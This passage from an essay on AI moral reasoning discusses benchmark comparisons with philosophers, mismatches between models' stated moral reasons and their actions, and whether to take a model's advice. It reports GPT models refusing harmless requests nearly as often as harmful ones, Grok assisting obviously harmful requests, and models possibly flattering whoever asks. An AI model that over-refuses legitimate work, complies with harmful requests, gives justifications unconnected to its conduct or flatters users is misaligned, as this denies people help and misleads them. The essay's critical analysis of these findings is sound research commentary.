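| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared lists from 11 models with the philosophers' lists on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' list. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule about generality. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' essay scores by 18.4 points on average.

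This is good evidence that the models can name most of the considerations philosophers think relevant, but weaker evidence that they reason well. Mistral 7B, a small model, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its essays were far worse. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. But it may show that listing considerations is easy, since points about consent, honesty and the people affected will fit almost any dilemma. The count of extra points may also favour GPT-5.4, which helped to decide which points were unique to one side. Its own lists came out best, with more than four unique points for every one that only the philosophers had. Zhu and Lazar counted a point only if a separate measure of similarity in wording agreed, which reduces the risk of favouritism but does not remove it.

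The essays are closer to what we want from an adviser, because their writers have to decide which points matter most and what follows from them. Ross thought this was the part of ethics where even people have only probable opinion.

### Stated reasons and actual conduct

A model that gives excellent reasons for a verdict may not have reached it for those reasons. In 33 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the models had reached those verdicts for the reasons they gave.

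*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some reason to be suspicious of language models' moral explanations. It classified the explanations of 13 models by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to reasoning from general principles. Whatever their size or design, the models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, which most people do not. In some models, the stated justification also did not match the chosen action. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests, as an inference from correlations, that models pick up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning in training without the development that normally leads to it. The mismatch between reasons and actions is more worrying than the rhetoric, since a person can also learn a grand moral vocabulary from books and use it sincerely.

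Lazar describes two experiments that come closer to testing what models do. In one, some users asked for help getting round a rule that was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody, and others made requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often in the first kind of case as in the second. xAI's Grok helped with most requests of both kinds, including many that were obviously harmful. Claude and Google's Gemini told the two apart better, but all the models were too ready to enforce bad rules. The GPT models seem to have learned that people enforce rules, but not to ask whether a rule should be enforced. Lazar blames this on how developers train the models, not on any limit to what the models could learn.

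The other experiment tested whether models' preferences are coherent. Lazar's group wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, as saving two lives is better than saving one. They had models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times over. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement more often the better its outcome. GLM 4.5 Base, which had only learned to predict text, scored 10% for coherence, and the best of the fully trained models scored between 70% and 80%. The models did better on statements close to what developers train them on, which suggests to Lazar that their apparent character may not extend to unfamiliar situations, though he has not yet tested this explanation.

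Coherence matters most for the fourth achievement, because we can't predict how a model will act from what it says about right and wrong unless the two are connected. Snoswell and colleagues think that models understand morality much better than they behave. Some views of moral judgement rule this out. Motivational internalists hold that judging you ought to do something necessarily involves some disposition to do it, so a model with no such disposition would not be making moral judgements at all, however well it wrote about them. Developers can train a model to act on its verdicts, and an internalist might accept that disposition as enough. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. On that view, training a model to turn down the concert would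 not make it care about your neighbour.

### Taking a machine's advice

You may be able to learn what you ought to do from a machine that doesn't care about your neighbour. Enoch's argument for deference applies to any adviser that is right more often than you are. As with human advisers, it is hard to find out whether a model is more reliable than you are.

Some of the usual signs of good moral judgment are harder to read in a machine. A model has no stake in your quarrel with your sister, but it may have learned to please whoever is asking, in which case she would get a sympathetic answer too if she asked. Its knowledge of ethical theories is weak evidence of good judgment, since models are trained on texts about all of them. A record of advice that looked good in hindsight would be better evidence, but developers replace their models so often that you might be judging one model by the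 record of another.

Asking a model for considerations is safer than asking it for a verdict. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that it will mention most of those a philosopher would, and perhaps some you had missed. You can then assess the reasons yourself, and they may be good even if they did not produce the model's answer. This is advice in Hills's sense, not testimony, and it could improve your understanding instead of replacing it. The model also has to get the relevant facts from you. If it does not check whether your neighbour has another lift, its reasons may be irrelevant. Only 3 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information.

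Millions of people can consult the same model, so its mistakes may spread much further than an unwise aunt's. They would also be harder to notice. If you and three friends all asked the same model about the concert, your agreement would not be further evidence that its answer was right, because you would all be relying on the same source.
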